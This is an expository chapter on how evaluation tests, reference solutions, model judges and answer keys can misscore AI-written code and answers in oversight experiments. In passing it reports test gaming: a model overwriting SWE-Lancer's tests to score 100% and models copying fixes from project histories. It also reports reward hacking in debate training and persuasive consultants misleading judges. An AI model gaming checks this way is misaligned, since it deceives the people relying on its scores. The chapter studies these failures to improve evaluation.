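For Python650, the researchers ran tests to confirm each planted bug. Experimenters can also run tests on unaltered code and use the results to judge whether it is correct. This is cheaper than asking a programmer and usually gives the same result every time, but tests can pass incorrect code and fail correct code.

### How tests decide that code is correct

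A unit test runs one small part of a program, usually a single function, on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. A hidden test suite is a collection of tests that the writer of the code can't see, so they can't tailor the code to the tested inputs. The code counts as correct if it passes every test.

A reference implementation is a program that the experimenter believes to be correct. The experimenter runs it and the new code on the same inputs, and counts the new code as correct if the outputs match. Nobody has to work out the expected outputs by hand, so testing a thousand inputs takes little more work than testing ten.

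Suppose the task is to write a function that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest. One model's function also removes duplicates, which nobody asked for. The hidden suite contains only the first three tests in this table.

| Input | Correct output | Model's output | In the suite? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 1, 2, 3 | yes |
| 5, −1 | −1, 5 | −1, 5 | yes |
| empty list | empty list | empty list | yes |
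| 2, 1, 2 | 1, 2, 2 | 1, 2 | no |

The function passes all three tests although it is wrong. A second model writes a function that sorts every list correctly and names it `sort_list`. The tests call a function named `order_numbers`, a name that isn't in the task description, so the correct solution fails every test.

### Tests that pass wrong code

In *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023), Liu, Xia and colleagues measured how much wrong code a popular test suite, HumanEval, failed to catch. HumanEval has 164 short Python tasks with an average of 9.6 tests each. The researchers' tool, EvalPlus, used ChatGPT to generate about 30 difficult inputs per task from the reference solution. It then altered these slightly, for example by adding one to a number or repeating an item in a list, to create up to 1,000 more. This raised the average to 764 tests per task.

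The table shows the share of tasks that four models solved on the first attempt. The models are long out of date, but the effect of the tests is still useful to know.

| Model | Original tests | With added tests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama | 73.2% | 64.6% |
| Phind-CodeLlama | 71.3% | 67.1% |

Phind-CodeLlama was only about three tasks behind ChatGPT before the change and only about six ahead after it. The choice of tests mattered more than the number. When Liu and colleagues kept an average of only 16 well-chosen tests per task, GPT-4 scored 78.0%, almost as low as with the full set.

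Later collections use problems from real software. SWE-bench pairs problems reported in 12 open-source Python projects with the changes that fixed them. A model receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and writes its own fix, which is checked with hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed, while others already pass and should continue to pass. In 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of the problems, with three engineers on each, and published 500 that seemed sound as SWE-bench Verified.

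Some wrong patches still pass the tests. Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) give an example in *UTBoost* involving a function that fits a curve to data points and has to handle missing values. The original test left out values from both coordinates at once, so it missed an error in an AI system's patch that occurred when only one coordinate had missing values. The researchers used GPT-4o to write extra tests for the SWE-bench problems, and two of them reviewed the cases where an AI patch behaved differently from the human one. They judged the original tests insufficient for 26 of the 500 problems. Of the 584 AI patches that had passed the original tests on those 26 problems, 92 were wrong.

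They also found that the program that reads the test results often misread them, for instance when one result ran over two lines. Fixing the program exposed 79 wrong patches, a few of which the extra tests had also caught. The corrections affected 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) cite this result in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which sets out the Agentic Benchmark Checklist. Its two main conditions are that a system should be able to complete a task only if it has the ability the task is meant to measure, and that it should get credit only if it has completed the task. They applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks. Seven violated the first condition, and the same number violated the second.

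One of the ten was KernelBench, in which models write kernels, small programs that run on graphics chips. KernelBench compares each kernel with a reference implementation on random inputs. The numbers vary, but the arrays that hold them always have the same shape and memory layout, so a kernel that works only for that shape and layout will pass. Zhu and colleagues re-examined kernels from an earlier project and found that testing with a fixed shape and layout had overstated the share of correct ones by about 31 percentage points.

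The checklist therefore includes checks that random inputs cover the relevant shapes, layouts and ranges of values, and that the output depends on those inputs. For example, a common function in neural networks replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If every random input is negative, a program that always returns zero will match the reference.

A hidden test suite also has to stay out of the model's reach. SWE-Lancer, another of the ten collections, stored its tests in a password-protected archive, but a model could overwrite the files without knowing the password. Zhu and colleagues found that a model could score 100% without solving any task by replacing the tests with one that always passes.

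*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) estimates how many passing patches in SWE-bench Verified are wrong. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the human developer changed when fixing the problem. The researchers took the passing patches from three AI coding systems and ran all the project's other test files too. On average, 7.8% of the patches failed. The researchers count these as wrong, although some of the developers' tests may have been too strict.

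They then used a language model to write tests that gave different results for the AI patch and the human patch. They found such tests for 29.6% of the passing patches. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and were certain that 22 were wrong. Combining both checks, they estimate that about 11% of passing patches are wrong and that these raise the systems' scores by about six percentage points.

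### Tests that fail correct code

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that progress had slowed, and the company wanted to know whether the models or the problems were the cause. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems.

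| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests require details of the solution that the description doesn't specify | 35.5% |
| Tests check behaviour that the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% |
| Other | 5.1% |

As in the sorting example, one real problem has tests that require a function name its description doesn't mention. The problem asks for a tool that draws diagrams of Python programs to show the types that programmers have declared. The human developer happened to write a helper function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by name, so a solution that produces perfect diagrams without a function of that name will fail. In another problem, the human developer fixed three faults in a mathematical function at once, and the tests check all three even though the description covers only one.

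The 59.4% error rate applies only to the problems OpenAI audited, which a strong model often failed, and not to the whole collection. As in Humanity's Last Exam, choosing problems this way concentrates the faulty ones. The audit found about 82 faulty problems, so if its verdicts are right, at least 16% of the 500 are faulty. It did not examine the 362 problems that o3 solved reliably, some of which may have tests that are too weak. Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

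A model can still pass an unfair test if it has seen the human solution in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. The tests for one of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description did not specify. The model's reasoning included the detail that the project had added a setting of that name around version 4.1. Unfair tests can make a model that has memorized the solution look better than one that solved the problem from the description.

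OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it and withdrew the recommendation in July 2026. It has 731 public tasks, which are longer and meant to be more realistic. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of them as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 to be broken (27.4% of all public tasks). Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken overall.

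This figure covers weak tests and misleading descriptions as well as tests that are too strict. The two reviews differed most on weak tests, which the engineers chose as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%. Without these tasks, the totals fall to about 25% and 23%. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes an independent audit of the whole collection. The audit found that 15% to 24% of the tasks were unsolvable because they were ambiguous or their tests were too narrow. OpenAI's reviewers did not examine the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so they could have missed some faults.

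The best score on SWE-bench Pro had already reached 80.3%, but no model could score much above 70% if the broken tasks rejected every solution. The leading model must therefore have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Weak tests could explain some of this, and models may have guessed or remembered unstated details. Models could also pass by copying. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

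### Comparing tests with the people who maintain the code

The maintainers who run an open-source project decide whether to merge a patch into it, and they consider more than whether the code works. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, has run two studies comparing maintainers' decisions with test results.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) covers 18 tasks, drawn from two large projects, that had taken human developers an average of 1.3 hours each. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted them without seeing the tests and passed 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its patches, four of which had passed. None was good enough to merge as it stood. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one did not do what the task required. The reviewers estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to fix a passing patch.

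This was a small study, and METR's staff had to guess what the maintainers would accept. In the second study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 problems in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers knew that the patches had passed automated tests but not who or what had written them. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a reason. METR told them not to reject a patch for lacking its own tests, since nobody had asked the models to include any.

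The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR treated this as the best score a patch writer could expect, and divided the models' acceptance rates by 0.68. A model whose patches the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%.

On average, the maintainers' acceptance rate was 34.9 percentage points below the test score before this adjustment and 24.2 points below it afterwards. These gaps imply that about 58% of patches passed the tests and that maintainers accepted about 23%, or 33% after adjustment. At the adjusted rate, maintainers would reject a little over 40% of the patches that passed the tests, which METR describes as roughly half.

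The adjustment depends on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points. Changing it by that much in either direction still leaves an adjusted gap of about 16 to 30 points. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn to 43 in pytest.

Maintainers rejected some patches for poor style and others because they broke other code or didn't fix the problem. Objections to style don't seem to explain the whole gap between the test scores and the maintainers' judgments. When METR counted a patch as successful if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, the adjusted scores were still about half as high as the test scores.

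The comparison is unfair to the models in one respect, because human developers usually get comments and a chance to revise their work. METR does not claim that the models were incapable of writing acceptable patches, and suggests better instructions might fix many of the faults. Newer models might also do better.

The maintainers also reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems. They would have merged a failing patch for only one problem. This result seems to conflict with OpenAI's finding that tests often reject correct solutions, possibly because METR did not choose the 31 patches at random and the two studies measured different things. OpenAI's engineers looked for tests that could reject a correct solution, even if the patches that failed them were wrong for other reasons. If the maintainers refused a working patch because it was badly written, METR would not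 have counted the test as too strict.

### When the overseer is right and the tests are wrong

An overseer who rejects a patch that passed the tests may have found a fault that the tests missed. If the tests are the reference standard, the experimenter will record the rejection as a mistake.

Suppose an overseer reviews 100 patches that all passed the tests, and 11 are wrong, in line with Wang and colleagues' estimate. Working alone, the overseer accepts all 100. With an AI critic's help, the overseer rejects eight of the wrong patches and two correct ones.

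| | Alone | With the critic |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 89% | 95% |
| Score against the tests | 100% | 90% |

The critic makes the overseer six points more accurate, but the experimenter would report that it made them ten points less accurate. Including patches that failed the tests would reduce this effect but not remove it. It would also introduce the opposite problem, because an overseer who accepted a correct solution that lacked `get_annotation` would be marked wrong.

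An overseer can do well in such an experiment by learning how the test writers think, even if they judge code poorly. For example, they might check whether a patch uses the function names the project's developers would use, rather than whether it solves the problem. This is less likely in experiments with inserted bugs.

The overseer also needs to know which question to answer. An overseer who rejects a working patch because nobody could maintain it will be scored as wrong if the tests check only whether the code works. An experimenter can ask separately whether the code solves the problem and whether it is fit to merge, and use the tests to score only the first answer.

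### Remedies and what they miss

Adding tests can catch more wrong code, and it needn't cost much. Yu and colleagues spent an average of $1.60 per problem generating them, not counting the time to run and review them. But correct code that already fails a test will still be marked wrong after more are added, because code has to pass every test to count as correct. If a new test is too strict, even more correct code will fail. Experimenters have to change overly strict tests or state the required names and behaviour in the task description.

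Yu and colleagues' method also finds a gap in the tests only if some AI-written patch has a fault that the tests miss. Any other gap will stay hidden until a new model writes a patch that exposes it.

Comparing code with a reference implementation on random inputs can reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, provided the inputs are well chosen. In the sorting example, the faulty function fails only on lists with duplicates. If each list has three random whole numbers between 1 and 1,000, only 0.3% of lists contain a duplicate, and 100 lists have about a 26% chance of exposing the fault. If the numbers are between 1 and 10, 28% of lists contain a duplicate, and ten lists have a 96% chance of exposing the fault.

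The reference can also be wrong. Liu and colleagues found 18 defects in HumanEval's reference solutions, affecting 11% of the tasks. One solution, meant to check whether a date was valid, rejected the 31st of every month because of missing brackets. None of the original tests included such a date. Liu and colleagues rewrote the reference solutions before comparing other code against them, because otherwise correct code would have failed.

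Some differences from the reference aren't errors. A task description may not say what a function should do with a negative length or an empty list, and two programmers can reasonably make different choices. For 83 of the HumanEval tasks, Liu and colleagues wrote rules that excluded invalid inputs from the comparison. Such rules are harder to write for a large project. Wang and colleagues examined 77 patches and were certain of an error in only 22, but an experimenter who treated every difference as an error would have called all 77 wrong.

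Human reviewers can settle these cases, and can also decide which is right when an overseer and the tests disagree. In the example with the critic, a reliable reviewer would find that the overseer was right about eight of the ten rejected patches, which would raise its score from 90% to 98%. As with an answer key, rechecking only the disagreements overstates the overseer's accuracy. Its true accuracy is 95%, because the overseer and the tests both accepted three wrong patches.

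Reviewing code takes time, and reviewers disagree. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had merged. But they rated those patches 90% of the way to acceptable on average, so many of the rejections were probably about details. An experimenter who wants to correct a test result should therefore ask reviewers for an input on which the code fails. Anyone can then run the code on that input to check whether the reviewer is right, and the experimenter can add the input to the test suite for the next overseer.

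## Stronger AI models in the place of the expert

Human reviewers are slow, and most questions outside programming cannot be checked by running a test, so some experimenters use a stronger AI model to do the expert's work. How far they can trust the result depends on which part of the work the model does.

### Four jobs for a model

For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with worked answers, which took about an hour each. One question concerns telephones leased for two years from 1 April, with payments of $3,000, $9,000 and $9,000, and asks how the lease affects the accounts to 31 December. The payments come to $10,500 a year, so the expense for nine months is $7,875. An experimenter could use a model here in four ways:

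- The model writes the reference answer, so it has to arrive at $7,875 itself.
- The model compares an overseer's answer with a reference that someone else wrote. It only has to read well enough to see whether the two match.
- The model judges an answer without a reference. It needs to know the accounting rule and apply it, which takes the same expertise as answering the question.
- The model serves as the ceiling, meaning that the experimenter treats its performance as the best an assisted overseer could achieve.

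Models that write reference answers can make many mistakes. GPT-4 wrote the reference answers for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench, a collection of test conversations. Krumdick and colleagues found that 15 of these answers were wrong or reached the right result by invalid reasoning. Newer models would do better on the same questions, but experimenters now also ask harder ones.

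### Judging with and without a reference

Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 answers from six models to the finance questions and the 40 MT-Bench questions, whose references they had corrected. Three people marked each answer. Five of the models then acted as judges. The table shows GPT-4o's agreement with the human verdicts (Cohen's kappa) when it judged which of two answers was correct.

| Had GPT-4o answered the question correctly itself? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Human-written reference |
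|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |

Without a human reference, GPT-4o judged well only on questions it could answer, but with one it judged almost as well on questions it had got wrong. The much smaller Qwen 2.5 7B could judge better with a human reference than GPT-4o could without one.

Using a model to write the reference answers saves the expert's writing time, but the expert still has to check that they are right. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' kappa was 0.69 with human references and 0.61 with GPT-4o's answers, which people had checked. It fell to 0.46 with no reference and to 0.21 with references into which the researchers had put a mistake. These figures describe fairly clear cases, because the researchers left out the 14% of answers on which the human markers reached no clear verdict.

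Other studies confirm that comparing an answer with a reference is relatively easy. In *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a human annotator agreed with a judge that had the correct answers in 98% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of question. The people who check such a judge may not need to be specialists either. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), two of the paper's authors graded answers to legal questions using the official answers and the relevant documents, and agreed with a kappa of 0.88.

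An AI judge can agree with people on most answers and still distort the score. The judge in *Beyond Case Law* matched the human verdict on 88.3% of answers. It rejected another 10.8% that people had accepted, often because they were vague but not wrong, and accepted the remaining 0.9%, which people had rejected. As a result, GPT-4o, the model being graded, scored 62.1% according to the judge and 72.0% according to people. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that judges can also mark down correct answers that the reference omits.

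Model judges do worse on specialist work that has no single reference answer. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), specialists and a model judge chose the better of two pieces of advice. Dietitians agreed with the judge 64% of the time and with each other 75% of the time. For mental health specialists, the figures were 60% and 72%. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) reports that a model's grades on a Polish legal exam differed substantially from the human examiners' grades. Both studies used older models, so current judges may match experts more closely.

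### Replacing the non-expert

In artificial sandwiching, a weak or deliberately restricted model plays the non-expert. For example, a model that can read only short passages might question another that has read a whole book. Experimenters can try a new method on models within hours, whereas experiments with people usually take several weeks to set up. The task can also be easy for most people, as long as the weak model can't do it alone.

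The experimenter gives up practice in working with real people, whose misunderstandings may differ from a small model's. It's also unclear whether the two models' goals differ. If they are versions of the same assistant and differ only in ability, the weak one should let the strong one do the task and has no reason to oversee it. The experimenter may have to create a conflict, for instance by instructing one side of a debate to argue for a wrong answer. In chess, a strong engine could serve as the expert, and a copy that sometimes recommends losing moves could serve as the untrustworthy assistant. The results may then apply only to that kind of conflict.

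Replacing the non-expert with a weak model doesn't change who knows the right answer. The experimenter can still score the weak model against an answer key, though any errors in the key can affect the scores. If a model or program also replaces the expert, its verdicts need a separate justification.

Using a program in place of an expert is easy to justify in an experiment based on the party game Codenames, in which a player gives a one-word clue that should lead a partner to the good words on the table and away from the bad ones. Researchers trained a language model to give clues to a program that guessed words in order of their similarity to the clue. The overseers were also programs, and some ignored part of the word list when they judged a clue. The reference overseer considered the whole list and could predict the result exactly by querying the guessing program about which words were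 closer to the clue. A model that judges legal advice has no comparable access to the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues used models in all three roles for their main experiment, which tested a way of turning a vague request for a website into detailed requirements. Models wrote a target document for each of 37 test cases, based on real websites. DeepSeek-R1 played the non-expert user and had the target in its instructions. Qwen3-235B played the expert and checked what share of the target's requirements the finished document met.

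The method asks the user to choose between simple options or rank them. When GPT-5 wrote the documents, it met 67.0% of the requirements with this method and 50.3% after an ordinary conversation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved from 56.5% to 61.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 35.9% to 55.4%.

The judge mainly had to compare a document with a list, which makes its verdicts fairly credible. Mistakes in the target also matter less than mistakes in an answer key, because the target defines what this particular user wants. The simulated user is a greater concern, because it can consult a complete description of its idea before answering, and a real person with a vague idea can't. Zhou and colleagues compared the simulator with real users' interactions. They also had people judge some of the websites built from the documents, and those people found an improvement too.

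### Weak-to-strong generalization

Burns and colleagues (2023) trained a strong model on labels from a weaker one and found that the strong model could outperform the weaker one, which they called weak-to-strong generalization. They measured accuracy against labels that came with the task, so the result doesn't depend on another model's opinion of the strong model.

The experiment also needs a performance ceiling, which researchers get by training the same strong model on the correct labels. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 12 pairs of models on 15 language tasks. The table gives average accuracy.

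| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong student before training | 75.1% |
| Weak supervisor, already trained for the task | 79.2% |
| Strong student trained on the weak supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Strong student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |

By this measure, the student closed 46% of the gap between its supervisor and the ceiling. Goel and colleagues argue that the ceiling is too low, because the weak supervisor can answer some questions that the strong model gets wrong even after training on correct labels. The student that learned from the supervisor answered 42.2% of those questions correctly. Including the supervisor's knowledge raises the estimated ceiling to 89.2%, which means the student closed only 33% of the gap. The strongest model in an experiment can therefore perform below the level that the models could reach by combining their knowledge.

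### Mistakes that models share

If a judge makes the same mistakes as the model it is checking, it will approve them. Goel and colleagues measured how similar two models' mistakes are with Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement, or CAPA:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

CAPA resembles Cohen's kappa, but its expected agreement depends on how accurate the models are. It is how often two models would agree if each kept its usual accuracy, their answers were independent, and their mistakes were spread evenly over the wrong options. Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would be expected to agree on 65.3% of them. If they actually agree on 80%, their CAPA is 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option, not just its final choice.

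Nine models then judged the written answers of 39 others without a reference answer. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the small Qwen model scored only 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and the Llama model scored 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. Choosing a judge from a different company may therefore not be enough to remove the bias.

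Similarity also increased with ability across 130 models, even between models from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same trend in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, which compared 71 models on MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random.

Kim and colleagues also used the answers of single models as answer keys. Each key made weaker models look more accurate than they were and stronger models look less accurate. A judge that gets a question wrong marks other models' correct answers as wrong. For the same reason, an experimenter whose only expert is a model can't tell when an assisted overseer has surpassed that model.

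Wrong answer keys may explain part of the trend towards more similar mistakes. When two good models both give the right answer to a question with a wrong key, researchers will record a shared mistake. Suppose 5% of the keys for a set of four-option questions are wrong, and the models' real mistakes are independent and evenly spread:

| True accuracy of both models | Apparent agreement when both are marked wrong | Apparent CAPA |
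|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.03 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.28 |

If the answer key had no errors, agreement would be 33% and CAPA would be zero in both rows. Since about 6% of MMLU questions are flawed, the real increase in shared mistakes is probably smaller than the measured increase.

The rate at which models agree when both are wrong can also make shared errors seem more common than they are. If two models give the same wrong answer to two questions, and each misses ten others that the other model gets right, their agreement when both are wrong is 100%. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) instead divides shared wrong answers by all the cases in which at least one model is wrong. In this example, that gives 2 out of 22, or 9%.

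Shared mistakes limit what an experimenter can gain from a panel of models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority answer of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model gave the right answer, but the others often outvoted it.

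A panel can also hide a real dispute between experts. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three examiners and 26 models graded the same 15 answers to Thai law questions. The examiners split between two coherent interpretations where the regulations didn't specify how to grade the reasoning. The models overwhelmingly agreed with the majority of the examiners. An experimenter who counted all 29 votes would have concluded that the minority interpretation was almost certainly wrong.

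Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, found much weaker evidence of shared gaps in knowledge. Ali tested 24 models to see whether those that missed one question also tended to miss certain others. Apart from overall skill, the largest pattern came from a preference for particular answer letters, and it depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B. When Ali counted a question as correct only if the model got it right in every rotation of the options, only a marginal pattern remained. Two models can still choose the same wrong option without showing this pattern, so Ali's result doesn't contradict the others. It does suggest that experimenters should rotate the options before measuring shared mistakes.

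### When models help correct the answer key

Shared mistakes are particularly hard to detect if models have also helped to correct the answer key. The worry is that the scoring becomes circular:

1. The best models outscore the experts who validate the questions.
2. Researchers therefore use models to find and correct errors in answer keys.
3. They then use the corrected keys to score models, including the assistants in oversight experiments.
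4. A high score may therefore show only that a model agrees with the models that helped correct the key.

GPQA supports the first premise, because the best models now score far higher on its Diamond subset than the experts OpenAI recruited to answer the same questions. The evidence from laboratory biology is weaker. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83% and humans 79% on 108 questions about laboratory procedures, a gap small enough to be chance. Outscoring a validator doesn't mean a model knows more than the person who wrote the question, who may have worked on that exact problem for years.

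The second and third premises describe what researchers already do. Models helped find errors in Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath, and developers use the corrected FrontierMath to compare new models. Relying on people alone may not be safer. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) warns that human annotations may no longer be reliable ground truth in some settings, and that judges trained on them inherit their biases.

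The usual reply to the conclusion is that people confirm each correction. Someone who could not have solved a problem may still recognise a missing factor of two once a model points it out. In mathematics, people can also check a proof line by line, and a program can check one written in a formal language. People then accept the correction because it has been checked, rather than because a model agrees with it.

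This reply works well when the evidence for a correction is easy to check, but people may accept some bad corrections. Suppose a collection has 1,000 questions, of which 100 have wrong keys. A model gives the right answer to 80 of those 100 and the same wrong answer as the key to the other 20. It also disagrees with 40 correct keys. Reviewers accept all 80 good corrections, but persuasive arguments lead them to accept 10 of the 40 bad ones.

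| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong keys | 100 | 30 |
| Wrong keys that count against the model | 80 | 0 |
| Wrong keys that count in its favour | 20 | 30 |
| Model's score | 88% | 97% |
| Model's true accuracy | 94% | 94% |

The corrected answer key is much better, but all of its remaining errors favour the model. An overseer who defers to that model would be marked correct for the same wrong answers. Reviewers could reduce the bias by solving each disputed question before they see the model's argument, but they would need the expertise that the model was supposed to replace. Formal proofs help only in fields that have them, and a valid proof can still answer a slightly different question from the one in the collection.

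### Auditing a model judge

Experimenters can test a model judge by having experts score some of the same work. Li and colleagues ran a large audit of this kind. Their system, LabCompiler, finds and repairs errors in written laboratory procedures and turns the procedures into instructions for machines and people. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored each repair from 0 to 2, based on whether it fixed the error and was consistent with a reference correction. The two models also scored other parts of the system's work.

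Eight biologists, each with three to five years of relevant experience, then scored a 30% sample of the responses. Two of them independently scored each response using the judges' rubric, without knowing which model had produced it or how the judges had scored it. Across the tasks, the experts' average scores differed from the judges' by −1.6 to +1.8 percentage points.

These small gaps show that the judges were neither much too generous nor much too strict overall, but the judges and experts may still have disagreed about individual responses. If experts accepted 50 of 100 repairs and a judge accepted the other 50, their averages would be identical even though they disagreed about every repair. Smaller disagreements can cancel out in the same way.

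A gap of 1.8 points can also matter when systems are close. On procedures with planted errors, LabCompiler scored 46.9 out of 100 without its memory of earlier repairs, a coding agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 46.8, and the best model working alone scored 45.4. A slight bias towards one system could change their order, but it probably couldn't explain the 54.0 that LabCompiler scored with its memory. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also one of the systems being compared, so the audit would be more informative if it reported a separate gap for each system.

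A smaller audit can look more convincing than it is. *Are LLM Assistants Regulatory Ready?* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the EU's AI Act, and a human reviewer agreed with the AI judge on all 50 sampled decisions. Even if the sample was random and the reviewer was always right, the judge could still be wrong on up to about 6% of decisions, at 95% confidence. A second model cannot replace the human reviewer. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), two AI judges had the verified solutions to an economics exam and agreed on 97.6% of responses. That agreement makes careless marking unlikely, but both judges could have misread the same solution.

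An audit should therefore report how often the judge and the experts agree on individual items, and how often the experts agree with each other. When the judge works without a reference, experts should also examine extra questions that the judge can't answer. If the judge can answer 90% of the questions in an experiment, a random sample of 50 will include only about five that it can't.

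## Choosing tasks because their answers can be checked

Experimenters can't score an overseer without knowing the right answers, so they tend to choose tasks where they have a practical way of finding them. A method that helps overseers on such tasks may not help them elsewhere. The argument behind this worry has four steps:

1. Researchers can score an oversight experiment only if they can check the answers.
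2. Developers need oversight most on tasks where nobody can check the answers.
3. The features that make answers checkable also affect how well an oversight method works.
4. The uplift that researchers measure is therefore not the uplift that developers would get where they most need it.

Suppose researchers can check the answers to 30% of the tasks on which people might use a method. The method raises accuracy by 15 points on those tasks and does nothing on the rest. An experimenter who tested only the checkable tasks would report an uplift of 15 points, but the average over all tasks is 0.3 × 15 + 0.7 × 0 = 4.5 points. A developer who needs the method only for the other 70% would gain nothing. If a persuasive assistant lowered accuracy on that 70% by five points, the average uplift would be one point. Testing more of the checkable tasks would make the 15-point estimate more precise but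 would not reveal the problem.

### Whether researchers need the answers

Researchers need to know the answer to a task, but they can sometimes know it without being able to check it, because they built it in. For example, researchers who trained a hidden objective into a model knew what it was, although nobody could have confirmed it by inspecting the model. Building in answers makes more experiments possible, but only on tasks where someone can do this.

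Measures that don't require knowing the correct answer are hard to interpret on their own. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had AI debaters argue for opposing answers while a judge picked one. They rated each debater by how often it persuaded the judge, which can be calculated without knowing which answer is correct. Using questions with known answers, they found that judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings.

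They also studied consultancy, in which a single party argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. More persuasive consultants made judges less accurate. The researchers could tell these cases apart only by comparing the judges' choices with stored answers. On a task without stored answers, they could not have known whether greater persuasiveness made judges more or less accurate.

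*A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) offers another measure, which is how strongly a method favours truth-telling over deception. Anyone using it therefore still has to know which statements are true.

### Where developers most need oversight

A developer that already has the right answers can reward a model for matching them and doesn't need an overseer's opinion. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) make this point about their own experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They trained a model to solve mathematics problems, with a weaker model judging its solutions, and used the known answers only to measure the results. They chose mathematics because it has known answers, but they expect methods like debate to matter most for work that doesn't, such as open-ended research, summaries of very long documents, and trade-offs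 between values.

When the judge worked alone, it approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% with the judge alone, 74.7% with the critic added, and 77.3% when the researchers instead rewarded the model for matching the stored answers. Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between using the judge alone and using the stored answers.

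A developer without stored answers couldn't have stopped training at either peak, because it wouldn't have known when accuracy was highest. The slower decline with the critic would have mattered more than the two-point difference. The researchers also had to limit critiques to 150 words, because in early trials the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won almost every time. A developer without the answers could have noticed those wins, but couldn't have checked whether the critic was right.

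In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) call a task fuzzy if it has no clear criteria for success. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to judge. For example, most people can tell whether a picture contains a bus, even if they can't write down a rule for it. Oversight is difficult for fuzzy tasks where human judgement is also systematically flawed.

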